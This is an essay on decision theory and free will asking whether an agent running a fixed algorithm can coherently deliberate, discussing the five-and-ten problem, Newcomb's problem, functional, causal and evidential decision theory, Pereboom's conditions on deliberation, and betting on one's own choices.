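# Can an agent that follows a fixed algorithm deliberate about which algorithm to follow?

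## The puzzle and the notions it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given its beliefs and desires. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Deliberation is the agent's comparison of its options before it settles on one. Philosophers have long restricted deliberation to matters that the agent can affect. The epigraph of Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) is Aristotle's version of this restriction, that we deliberate about things that "are in our power and can be done".

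The restriction is awkward for an agent that runs a fixed algorithm, meaning a deterministic step-by-step procedure that always returns the same output for the same input. Such an agent will output only one action, yet to find that action it has to compare it with actions it will never output. The same difficulty arises when the agent asks which algorithm it should follow, because the algorithm it already has will produce the answer. Philosophers interested in free will and rational choice have worked on this problem, as has a smaller group of writers, several of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who want to know how a reasoning program could make good decisions at all.

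### A program that chooses between $5 and $10

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss a choice that looks too easy to need a theory. A program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only the money matters. In a simplified form, the program and its surroundings look like this:

```
Agent:     for each option (5, 10):
               work out the payoff if Agent returns that option
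           return the option with the higher payoff

Universe:  run Agent
           pay out whatever Agent returns
```

Anyone reading this from outside expects the program to return 10. The trouble lies in the words "the payoff if Agent returns that option". If Agent returns 10, then its returning 5 is something that never happens, and the program still needs a figure for it. (Demski and Garrabrant's own program gets its figures by searching for proofs, and a misleading proof about itself can make it take the $5.)

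Textbook decision theory avoids this difficulty by treating the agent as separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, a character who plays a video game. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the input with the best result. He doesn't need to model himself because he isn't part of the game. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that environment, and since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the rest.

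Ordinary talk of "the program" runs several things together, and the arguments depend on keeping them apart.

- Source code is the written text that specifies the program. The agent itself may be able to read it.
- The algorithm is the procedure that the text describes. A translation into another programming language changes the text and can leave the steps as they were.
- The decision function is the mapping from inputs to actions. A rival program that sorts the bills by face value and returns the top one takes different steps, but it computes the same function on this problem.
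- An instance is a particular physical system running the algorithm at a particular place and time. Two laptops running Agent are two instances of one algorithm.
- A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every history of observations. If a lamp shows red or green before the choice, there are four policies, among them "take the $10 whatever the colour" and "take the $5 on red and the $10 on green".

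A decision function and a policy are easy to confuse because both assign actions to inputs. A decision function's inputs include the agent's beliefs and goals, so the same function would return 5 for an agent that wanted as little money as possible. A policy is a plan that one can write down and evaluate even if no agent's algorithm would produce it.

The difference between a function and an instance of it matters most when someone else can predict the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. They may differ in design, but both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so anyone who has seen one answer can be fairly sure of the other, even though no signal passes between the calculators. Telling whether two systems compute the same function is harder than this example suggests. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in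 *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured, and they have no general answer.

### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the puzzle can take the form of a short argument.

1. An agent that deliberates must regard more than one option as possible.
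2. What a fixed algorithm returns on a given input is a mathematical fact.
3. So every option except the one the algorithm returns is impossible.
4. Nobody can coherently deliberate among options known to be impossible.

The conclusion is that an agent which knows it runs a fixed algorithm cannot coherently deliberate.

The impossibility in step 3 is stronger than the one in debates about determinism. If physical laws and the past together determine what a person does, we can still describe a different past in which she does something else. We can't vary an algorithm's output this way. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if a decision function returns a certain output on a certain input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 has the same sum in every possible world. If a cosmic ray makes a laptop print "5", the laptop has malfunctioned and is no longer computing the function.

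Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states the clash in symbols. Let f be the agent's decision function and x the problem it faces. If b is the best action and f finds the best action, then f(x) = b. To find this out, the agent has to ask "what would happen if f(x) = c?" for another action c, but f(x) = c is logically false. Topper adds that "what if I had chosen c?", asked in regret, and "what if I choose c?", asked in deliberation, both amount to "what if f(x) = c?".

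Premise 4 also has a precise counterpart in probability theory. A common way to evaluate an action A is to compute the probability of each result B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If an agent is certain it will not take A, both of these probabilities are zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this leaves the agent with 0/0, which is undefined, so the formula gives A no score.

Each family of replies disputes a different part of the argument. Libertarians about free will, who hold that free choices are undetermined, can deny that premise 2 applies to people, but not that it applies to Agent, which runs a fixed algorithm by stipulation. Giving the program a coin does not help, because flipping it becomes another action on the list, alongside taking the $5 and taking the $10. Topper observes that a decision algorithm may well recommend randomising, as game theory often does,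 but that the recommendation to flip the coin is itself the deterministic output.

A different reply rejects premise 1, at least if "possible" means possible in fact. On this view, an agent can deliberate as long as it is not certain which option it will take, which philosophers call epistemic openness. The program's output can be mathematically determined even though the program has not yet computed it.

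Compatibilists, who think that free choice and determinism can go together, usually object to the word "impossible" in step 3. In one sense of "could", they say, Agent could return 5, because it would do so if its comparison favoured 5 and nothing outside the comparison prevents it. Yudkowsky's essay *Possibility and Could-ness* starts from the complaint that a machine cannot make choices because it could not have done otherwise, and tries to explain "could" without using "can" or "possible". In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) accepts that "nothing we do can possibly change our own decisions", any more than we can change whether a given number is prime. He proposes dropping the word "change" and saying that the agent determines the outcome. This seems right, and it explains why the computation has an effect, since the output depends on the comparison. It does not explain how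 the program should fill in the payoff for the $5.

The remaining replies concern premise 4. Some writers deny it outright because people reason about impossibilities all the time. Yudkowsky and Soares point to mathematicians, who comfortably suppose that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either that supposition or its denial is probably a contradiction. A claim about what would follow from something logically impossible is called a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check). This claim makes sense, and it would still seem sensible after a proof that P and NP differ. They also note the main difficulty, which is that anything follows from a contradiction in standard logic, so no counterpossible is formally better supported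 than its rivals. They doubt that a satisfactory general method for evaluating counterpossibles exists.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* contains a reply that does not dispute premise 4. An agent in the middle of deciding pictures several worlds, all but one of them logically inconsistent, but it does not yet know which ones. Even a confident guess about its own decision is not knowledge, so long as the agent allows some chance that further thought will change the answer. The agent can conclude from steps 2 and 3 that one of its two options is impossible, but premise 4 applies only if it knows which one. The argument therefore works only for an agent that can identify its output before it has finished deliberating. A program that can read its own source code might be such an agent.

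### Choosing an algorithm

Now suppose the program must choose among procedures instead of bills. The input is the question "which algorithm should I follow?", and the options might be "maximise the payoff", "minimise the payoff" and "take whatever comes first in the alphabet". Agent will process this input as it processes any other. Whatever it concludes is an output of the algorithm it already runs, and that output is a mathematical fact too. All four steps of the argument apply with "procedure" in place of "bill".

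Choosing among decision functions instead of outputs does not get rid of the impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if setting the output of the decision function it computes, which means asking "what if my function had a different output?". They also consider a variant in which the agent asks "what if I used a different function?" instead. This agent estimates how well it would do with each function in a candidate set, then imitates the best. The function that does this searching, call it d, is not in the set. Anyone who predicts the agent is predicting d, so to evaluate a candidate the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as though d behaved like the candidate. But d does not behave like the candidate, except where the two happen to agree, so the agent is again supposing that a fixed computation gives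 an output it does not give.

The question seems paradoxical partly because "choosing an algorithm" has at least three readings. An agent may be determining what its present function outputs, by completing the computation whose result is its decision. It may be adopting a different procedure for later, for example by rewriting its own code or making a resolution it cannot break. Or someone may be judging procedures from outside, as a programmer might before building the agent.

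A case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows that these questions have different answers. Two identical deterministic programs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each must cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each scores 2. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0.

A programmer writing the code that both copies will run should make it cooperate, because mutual cooperation scores 2 and mutual defection scores 1. Someone who can rewrite one copy after the copying should make it defect, because the rewrite doesn't affect the other copy and defecting adds 1 to the score whatever the other copy does. The hard case is the program itself, partway through its computation. If it assumes a fixed probability p that the other copy cooperates, it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1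 from defecting, so it defects. If it reasons that identical programs must act alike, it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein favour cooperation and acknowledge that many decision theorists think defection is rational.

The puzzle about fixed algorithms presses hardest on that middle-of-the-computation reading. Rewriting one's code for later is an ordinary action, and a fixed algorithm can output it; the agent then ends up running a different algorithm, even though it was settled from the start that it would. The programmer's options are not outputs of the program she is writing, so she can compare them without supposing that any computation misfires. (If she runs a fixed algorithm herself, the puzzle returns for her own decision about what to write.)

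### Newcomb's problem

Most of the literature tests these ideas on a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has already made her prediction and left.

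| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The main theories all tell the agent to maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the value of outcome o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o would come about, supposing the agent does a. The sum runs over all outcomes. Dollars can stand in for utility in this example. The theories differ only in what the arrow means.

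Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given that the agent has done a. The box is 99% likely to be full given that the agent one-boxes, and 99% likely to be empty given that the agent two-boxes.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box. With these sums, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

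In causal decision theory (CDT), the arrow represents what the act would cause. The predictor has left, so nothing the agent does now can affect what is in box B. The agent's probability q that box B is full must therefore be the same for both acts.

- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of q. The table gives the same result without probabilities, since the lower row is $1,000 higher than the upper row in each column. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes, and because the predictor usually predicts this, she typically leaves with $1,000.

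The 0/0 problem also arises here. Yudkowsky and Soares note that EDT recommends one-boxing unless the agent is already certain that she will two-box. If she is certain, she assigns one-boxing probability zero, so her calculation gives no value for it.

Defenders of CDT explain its poor winnings by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she responds only to the decision, not to how the agent reached it. They distinguish the claim that agents have no say in which procedure they implement from the claim that agents have no say in what they do. The puzzle raises a doubt about this distinction, because if a fixed procedure and an input together determine the action, an agent with no say in the procedure might appear to have no say in the action either. The distinction holds if having a say means that the action depends on the agent's own reasoning, as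 it does for a program that compares two bills.

Newcomb's problem also separates the readings of "choosing an algorithm". On his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he describes this as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer makes a decision. Agreement about the commitment therefore does not settle what an agent should do if she arrives at the boxes uncommitted.

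That agent's choice depends largely on what she treats as open. *Decision theory* (Salamon 2009) describes three ways to build an agent that evaluates its options by altering one item in a causal model of the world and working out what follows. If the item is the agent's action, the box contents stay fixed when the action varies, and the agent two-boxes. If it is the agent's "innards", the physical circuitry that the predictor scanned, then different innards would have led to a different prediction, and the agent one-boxes. The agent also one-boxes if the item is the output of the abstract computation it is running, the approach that FDT develops. The last two designs can still lead to different choices. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a distant opponent that has never scanned the agent but probably runs the same algorithm, an agent that varies its innards defects, while one that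 varies its algorithm's output cooperates.

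## Whether deliberation needs options that are really open

Options can be open in two senses. They are epistemically open when the agent is uncertain which one she will take. An option is metaphysically open if the past and the laws of nature leave it possible for the agent to take it. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, pictures metaphysical openness as a fork in a road through time with more than one branch available. In an example he gives, John is deliberating about whether to leave a room and doesn't know that the door is locked. As far as John knows, he may well leave, so leaving is epistemically open to him, but the locked door keeps it from being metaphysically open.

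John's case suggests that someone can deliberate without metaphysically open options. Philosophers mostly dispute what a deliberator has to believe about her options. The program that chooses between $5 and $10 might be in John's position if it knew nothing about how it works. An agent that knows it runs a fixed algorithm is worse off, because it knows that every option except one is closed.

### Van Inwagen's argument

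In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), van Inwagen argues that people who deny their own freedom contradict themselves whenever they deliberate. The argument has three steps when applied to a determinist.

1. Anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows by her behaviour that she believes she can do A and believes she can do B.
2. A determinist believes that the past and the laws of nature leave her able to do only one of them.
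3. So a determinist who deliberates has contradictory beliefs.

In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) quotes van Inwagen's claim that rejecting free will condemns a person to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

Step 2 is not true of a determinist who is also a compatibilist about the ability to do otherwise. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that a person can rationally accept compatibilism even if it is false. He therefore asks about "leeway sceptics", who believe that they never have real alternatives, rather than about everyone who believes in determinism. This is also the better question to ask about a fixed algorithm, because an agent that accepts that its other outputs are logically impossible is a leeway sceptic about its own decisions, whether or not it believes in determinism.

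Van Inwagen supports step 1 with the case of someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has no idea which is which. He expects the reader to find that she can't deliberate about which door to leave by, though she can deliberate about which handle to try. Cohen (2018), in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, pairs this with a case from Richard Taylor. A soldier knows that his superiors have posted today's order about bearing arms and that he will have to obey it, but he hasn't read it. He can't deliberate about whether to arm himself.

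Taylor and van Inwagen explain both cases by saying that the person doesn't believe she can do each of the things she is considering. If they are right, a leeway sceptic has the same problem with every choice, since she believes that only one of her options is ever open to her.

Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, replies that he deliberated one morning about what to wear while believing that earlier causes determined his choice. His example shows that determinists deliberate, which few people doubted, but an opponent can still say that he did so irrationally because his beliefs were inconsistent. A full reply has to explain what goes wrong with deliberation in the two-door case without implying that the same thing goes wrong when a determinist chooses clothes.

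### Pereboom's two conditions

Philosophers usually start by reading "can" as epistemic openness, so that "I can do either" means only "I don't know which I will do". A determinist can think this without contradiction because she lacks the time and the information about the past and the laws of nature that she would need to predict what she will do.

Epistemic openness alone doesn't explain the case of the two doors. The person in the room isn't certain whether she will leave by the left door, so both exits are epistemically open. In a 2014 book, Derk Pereboom therefore adds a second condition, a belief in the efficacy of deliberation. Caruso adopts both conditions.

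- Efficacy. To deliberate rationally about whether to do A1 or A2, an agent must believe two conditionals. If deliberating led her to judge A1 best, then under normal conditions she would do A1 on the basis of that deliberation. If it led her to judge A2 best, then under normal conditions she would do A2 on that basis.
- Openness. To deliberate rationally among several distinct actions, an agent must not be certain of any of them that she will do it, or that she won't. Each action must also meet one of two requirements. Either (a) her doing it is consistent with everything settled for her in the context, or (b) it conflicts with something settled for her, but she doesn't believe that it does.

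A proposition is "settled" for someone if she believes it and sets aside any doubts about it, for instance in order to deliberate. Pereboom holds that the two conditions, together with some uncontroversial ones, are sufficient for rational deliberation.

The efficacy condition accounts for the two-door case. The person in the room believes that one of the doors will stay shut whatever she concludes, so she can't believe of each door that she would leave by it if she judged it best. A determinist choosing between a blue and a white shirt can believe that she would wear whichever one she judged best, while also believing that the past has determined which judgement she will reach. The past determines her choice of shirt through that judgement, whereas the lock keeps the door shut regardless of what the person in the room judges.

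A belief in efficacy isn't sufficient either. Kapitan describes Nadia, who believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste and gets a rash from it, and she has concluded that these facts will cause her not to choose it. So chocolate is no longer an open alternative for her. Pereboom's openness condition implies this if Nadia is certain of her conclusion.

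In *Determinist deliberations*, Levy (2006) alters the two-door example to show that a locked option need not prevent deliberation. Sally knows one door is locked, but not which. She also knows the unlocked door is the one an infallible predictor has predicted she will choose. Levy thinks Sally can deliberate, because the door she goes through depends on her deliberation. This is plausible, but whether Sally meets the efficacy condition depends on how one reads its "if". Suppose the left door is locked. On one reading, if Sally had judged that door best, the predictor would have foreseen this and left it unlocked; on the other, she would have walked into a locked door. The same ambiguity arises in Newcomb's problem about the contents of the opaque box.

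Pećnjak and Anić (2026) reply in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation* that Sally has no reason to deliberate, because she can grab either handle without thinking and the door will open. That holds if both doors lead to the same corridor, but if there is $5 behind one and $10 behind the other, Sally has a reason to think first.

They also make the larger claim that nobody deliberates at all in a deterministic world. They argue that deliberation is something a person actively does and controls, but under determinism the initial state of the world and its laws control every thought. Any further control by the person would therefore be redundant in explaining what happens. The argument is weakest in calling that control redundant. Physical law determines that the $5-or-$10 program returns 10, but it does so through the program's comparison, and an explanation that left out the comparison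 would be incomplete. If we reserve the word "deliberation" for undetermined processes, the program doesn't deliberate, but it still has to work out what to return.

### Widerker's objection

David Widerker (2019) raises a more precise objection in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*. In his example, Jones has agreed to take part in an experiment. While he is asleep, the experimenters rearrange his brain so that, soon after waking, he will undergo a process that seems to him like composing a poem. They tell him this and he believes them. Jones won't regard himself as composing a poem in the ordinary sense, because he knows that the experimenters have determined each of his thoughts and that his feeling of directing those thoughts is an illusion.

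Suppose that the experimenters force deliberation on Jones instead. He again has reason to regard his feeling of control as illusory, so he isn't deliberating in the ordinary sense. Yet he seems to satisfy both of Pereboom's conditions, because he doesn't know which judgement he will reach and can believe that he will act on whichever one he reaches. A determinist believes that the past and the laws of nature determine her deliberation just as the experimenters determine Jones's. Widerker concludes that Pereboom can't explain why deliberation makes sense for her but not for Jones.

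As Cohen sets up the debate, the requirements concern what an agent is committed to believing on reflection. Jones would remember the experimenters after very little reflection, so it doesn't help much to reply that Jones won't be thinking about where the process came from while absorbed in it.

A better reply can draw on what Caruso says about a similar case of Cohen's. Betty can press a left button and receive $1,000, or a right button and send the $1,000 to Oxfam. Neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press, and will make her press it by slightly raising or lowering her egoism while she deliberates. Betty knows all this except how the coin landed. Cohen argues that she meets Pereboom's conditions and still can't rationally deliberate. A television viewer can't deliberate about which billiard ball to let a player pocket, because he has no influence on the player's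 stroke. Betty likewise has no influence on the neuroscientists, and what they do is enough to make her press a particular button. Cohen then extends the argument by small changes from Betty to someone whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of her life to press a particular button, then to someone whose upbringing determined which button she presses, and finally to an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

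Caruso accepts that Betty can deliberate either in all of the cases or in none, and thinks she can in all of them. The billiards viewer is different because his thoughts have no effect on the table. The causes of Betty's pressing a button, including the interference, run through her own motives and decision or, in Caruso's terms, her "agential structures".

How far this helps with Jones depends on what the experimenters did to him. If they let his values and beliefs determine his judgement, so that different reasons would have led him to a different one, he is like Betty and it seems fair to say that he deliberates. If they scripted his thoughts one by one, he would have reached the same judgement whatever the reasons were, because the script runs in his brain without any weighing of reasons. Widerker is right that Pereboom's conditions don't exclude the scripted version, because the efficacy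 condition covers only the step from judgement to action, not the earlier step from reasons to judgement. Cohen mentions a condition that would cover the earlier step by requiring a deliberator to believe that her action will come from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Unlike a scripted Jones, a determinist can believe this about herself.

The same distinction applies to programs. A programmer who writes "return 10" has scripted the answer. One who writes a loop that compares the payoffs has also determined the answer, but in a way that depends on the payoffs. If the envelope marked 5 held $20, the second program would return 5 and the first would still return 10.

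### An agent that can read its own code

Human determinists meet the openness condition easily because they know so little about the causes of their choices. A program may know much more. Suppose the $5-or-$10 program knows its own source code and the two payoffs but has not yet run the comparison. What it knows already entails that it will return 10, so "I will return 5" contradicts what it knows, although it hasn't yet derived the contradiction.

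Pereboom's openness condition allows this agent to deliberate because of requirement (b). Taking the $5 fails requirement (a), since it is inconsistent with facts that are settled for the program, but it satisfies (b), since the program doesn't believe there is an inconsistency. Pereboom includes (b) because he thinks a person can sometimes deliberate rationally about an option that conflicts with what she takes as settled, as long as she doesn't believe that it conflicts.

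Without that clause the answer changes. Cohen gives a shorter version of the openness condition, which requires all of an agent's beliefs to be consistent with each of its options. A program that knew its code and its input could never meet it. Kapitan calls an event contingent relative to a set of conditions if neither the event nor its absence is a consequence of them. In a later formulation that Cohen quotes, the deliberator has to believe that her choice is still contingent relative to her own beliefs. This is harder to apply to the program because the result depends on what "consequence" means. If it means everything that follows logically, the program can't believe its choice is contingent, because it knows that one of the two outputs follows from its code. The program can believe this if "consequence" covers only what it has derived so far.

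The program does know that one of its two options is ruled out. But (b) applies to each option separately, so, like premise 4 of the original argument, it is probably a problem only for an agent that knows which option is ruled out. The person facing van Inwagen's doors doesn't know this either, so she also meets the openness condition, but she can't deliberate because she fails the efficacy condition.

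The program seems to meet the efficacy condition on better evidence than any human has, because people sometimes judge one thing best and do another. The program can read in its own code that it returns whichever option its comparison ranks higher. But the condition also requires it to believe that it would return 5 if it judged the $5 best, and with these payoffs its code can't produce that judgement. So the program, unlike a human determinist, has to believe a counterpossible. If all counterpossibles count as true, the condition is trivially easy to satisfy, even for a program that ignored the result of its own comparison. Pereboom's condition can distinguish fixed algorithms that deliberate from those that don't only with an account on which some counterpossibles are true and others false.

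Chevarie-Cossette would still object. He argues that a person can deliberate rationally among several courses of action only if she can decide on one of them, and that nobody can rationally decide on a course she believes she can't pursue. He concludes that leeway sceptics can't deliberate fully rationally. In one of his examples, Cate is choosing between two films for the Palme d'Or when she comes to believe that one is ineligible. Even if she doesn't know which one, she can no longer rationally deliberate about which film to give the prize to.

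Cate's problem seems similar to the one with the two doors, since her verdict doesn't affect which film is eligible. The program's case is different because only the result of the comparison makes the impossible option impossible. And when the program chooses the $10, it doesn't believe that returning 10 is impossible.

Whether an agent can deliberate also depends on how much it has to infer from what it knows. If rational agents had to draw every consequence of their beliefs before they deliberated, requirement (b) would never help a program that knew its code, because the program would already have deduced that it returns 10. But for this program, deducing that result and making the choice are the same computation, so it would have to finish deliberating before it started. It is more reasonable to require the program to take account of only what it has worked out so far. It can then deliberate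 until it finds its answer or learns it some other way, such as by reading the log of an earlier run on the same input.

### "Could" as a label inside a search

Pereboom's conditions apply to an agent that already has a list of options. They don't explain how an option gets onto the list, or what a deterministic machine does when it treats something as possible. Daniel Dennett took up the second question in 1984 with an imaginary robot, the "Mark 1 Deterministic Deliberator". According to Cohen, Dennett thinks the robot has a real opportunity when the outcome of its deliberation will be the decisive factor in what happens.

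Yudkowsky's 2008 essays on free will, chiefly *Possibility and Could-ness*, suggest a mechanism. Many planning programs work by searching. In outline, the procedure is:

```
mark the present state as reachable
for each reachable state and each move available there:
    mark the state that the move leads to as reachable
rank the reachable states
return the first move on the way to the best one
```

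Given the two bills, this program marks both "holding $5" and "holding $10" as reachable, then ranks them and returns the move that leads to the $10. On Yudkowsky's account, the thought "I could take the $5" corresponds to the mark on "holding $5". The program ranks only marked states, so it has to mark them first. The mark isn't a prediction that the program may take the $5, and it doesn't imply that the ranking might come out differently on the same input. In this sense, "I could take the $5" is consistent with "my algorithm will return 10".

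The program's output depends on how it ranks its options, and a program that skipped the ranking would often return something worse. So there is a point in thinking about a decision that is already determined, which the fatalist denies.

The account gives sensible results for the earlier cases. If a search includes the information that one of two doors is locked, but not which one, it can mark "have tried the left handle" as reachable, but it has no basis for marking "outside, by the left door" as reachable. "Could" judgements can also be mistaken, as when John's search marks the corridor as reachable because his picture of the building doesn't include the lock.

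An online essay, *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, gives a different account, in which "could" is how an algorithm experiences being unable to know its choice before making it. Its author noted when publishing it that they did not currently endorse it. The account is close to what *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* calls an ignorance account. Both sides of the free will debate can use such accounts, which might explain either what our freedom consists in or why we seem free when we aren't.

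But ignorance alone is too broad to be the whole explanation. A calculator halfway through 6288 + 1048 doesn't have the answer yet, but nobody thinks it could return 7337. It has no list of candidate answers to choose among. The ignorance can also be absent. A commenter on the essay points out that people can often prove what a particular algorithm will do, although no method works for all algorithms. Yudkowsky's account doesn't depend on ignorance in the same way, because the search marks the $5 as reachable even if the programmer knows what the output will be.

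Van Inwagen could accept the search account as a description of how people come to believe that they have alternatives, and still say that the belief is false. Answering him requires the further claim that "could" in ordinary deliberation means no more than the mark does. That claim is plausible for planning a route but more doubtful for blaming someone, where people often seem to want "could" to mean something stronger.

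The other omission matters more for decision theory. To mark states as reachable, the search needs a model of where each move leads. This is easy with two bills on a table, because the model can treat the move as an outside input. If a predictor has already scanned the program, the model must also specify whether the contents of the opaque box vary with the move. The program can't use the marks to determine this, because it marks states as reachable only after the model has specified where each move leads.

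### Deliberation as discovery

*Decisions are not about changing the world*, an online essay, responds to determinism differently, describing decisions as a way of "learning what world you live in". It compares a person to a passenger who turns a steering wheel that isn't attached to anything and keeps revising a map as new landscape comes into view. The passenger experiences accurate guesses about the route as choices.

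The essay uses this picture to simplify decision problems. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem has only two possible worlds. In one the agent takes one box and gets the million, and in the other she takes both and doesn't. She can't take both boxes and get the million, so she has no reason to try. Two players who are certain to reason alike in a Prisoner's Dilemma also face only two possible worlds. According to the essay, a world in which they choose differently from each other is as impossible as one in which 1 = 2.

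This is partly right. When the $5-or-$10 program finishes its comparison, it learns a fact about the world, and it may be able to infer other facts from that one. The search account leaves this out, even though an agent facing a predictor has good reason to care what its choice would be evidence for.

But the method doesn't solve the original puzzle. If the players run a fixed algorithm, they either both cooperate or both defect, and the other outcome is as logically impossible as 1 = 2. The essay's method includes both outcomes because the players don't yet know which one is real. It therefore relies on epistemic openness, and it needs a reason to include one logically impossible world and exclude another.

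The passenger comparison also gets the order of explanation wrong, because the program produces its output by comparing payoffs. A passenger who stops looking out of the window still arrives, but if the program stopped comparing payoffs and waited to find out what it would return, it would return nothing. One commenter on the essay makes the related complaint that a fake steering wheel makes sense only by contrast with real ones, which steer cars even though cars obey the laws of physics.

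Chevarie-Cossette distinguishes two questions that are conflated in the discovery view. Answering "Will I take the $10?" means forming a belief, and a bystander with a copy of the agent's source code could answer it too. The agent answers "Shall I take the $10?" by making a decision. For an agent running a fixed algorithm, both questions have the same correct answer, and ordinarily the agent can tell what it will do only because it has decided.

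## Whether one can predict a choice while making it

A program that finds its output in the log of an earlier run has nothing left to decide. Some philosophers think much weaker information also interferes with deliberation, so that someone choosing between two acts can't even think it 70% likely that she will do the first. Isaac Levi's slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn defended a similar view in 1977.

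The dispute is about act credences. An act credence is an agent's degree of belief that she will do something, held while she is deliberating about whether to do it. The thesis has three versions, which differ in strength.

- No certainty. A deliberating agent isn't certain of any of her options that she will take it, or that she won't.
- No probability. A deliberating agent has no act credences at all.
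- No use. A deliberating agent may have act credences, but they don't help her work out what to do.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) separately suggests that an observer with full information can't always predict a free agent, even one who never randomises. The preceding claims are not about what other people can predict.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, examined Spohn's and Levi's arguments and concluded that deliberation is compatible with self-prediction. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied with a more careful statement of his view. His no-certainty version requires each option to be a "serious possibility", meaning that nothing the agent is certain of rules it out. An option with a probability of zero can meet this requirement. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, it is logically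 possible that the share of heads never settles at one half, even though the probability of this is zero.

Levi also denies that act credences are incoherent. He says an agent could have them, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. He rules out act credences that also set her betting rates and so enter into her calculations of expected value. His view is closer to the no-use version than his slogan suggests.

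### Betting on one's own choice

The betting argument relies on Frank Ramsey's 1926 method of measuring belief. If someone will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.7, and by Ramsey's method so is her credence. This method fails when she bets on her own choice.

Suppose an agent can do A, which is worth 10 to her, or B, which is worth 8. Without any bets, she does A and gets 10. Now someone offers her one of two tickets, priced in the same units.

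- The ticket on A pays 5 if she does A. If she buys it at price p and does A, she ends up with 15 − p. This is better than 10 as long as p is below 5, so she will pay up to 5. Her betting rate for A is 5/5 = 1.
- The ticket on B pays 5 if she does B. If she buys it and does B, she ends up with 13 − p. This is better than 10 as long as p is below 3, so she will pay up to 3. Her betting rate for B is 3/5 = 0.6.

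She will do exactly one of the two acts, so their probabilities should sum to 1, but her betting rates sum to 1.6. The rates also depend on how much she values the acts. If B were worth 9, she would pay up to 4 for the ticket on B and her rate on B would rise to 0.8, although she would have learned nothing about her habits.

Betting rates that sum to more than 1 usually expose a person to a sure loss, because a bookmaker can sell her both tickets. This agent avoids that loss because she won't buy both. Once she holds the ticket on A, doing A brings her 15, while doing B would bring her at most 13, even with the ticket on B, so she won't pay anything for that ticket. Her rates aren't irrational, but they don't measure her beliefs.

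Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a bet on an act the agent is now choosing adds a prize to the reward for that act, so she can find the best combination of act and bet without consulting her credence that she will do the act.

The result also depends on the size of the prize. If each ticket pays 1 instead of 5, the ticket on B is worthless to her, because 8 + 1 is still less than 10. She will pay up to 1 for the ticket on A. Her rates are then 1 for A and 0 for B, which sum to 1 and correctly predict her choice. So small prizes avoid the impossible total, but they make her certain of what she will choose.

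Levi's main argument uses this certainty. An agent who prefers A to B should pay any price up to the full prize for a ticket on A. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will do A. B is then not an option for her under the no-certainty version. The same reasoning applies whenever an agent prefers some of her options to others, so a theory of rational choice would never rule out an available option. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has act credences of this kind, and he acknowledges that the argument works only if credences are betting rates.

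Rabinowicz objects to the step from preference to price. If the agent has any doubt that she will do A after buying the ticket, she should hesitate to pay 5 for it, since she can at best break even. If she thinks she will do A with probability 0.9 whether or not she buys the ticket, then the ticket is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her, so her betting rate equals her credence of 0.9.

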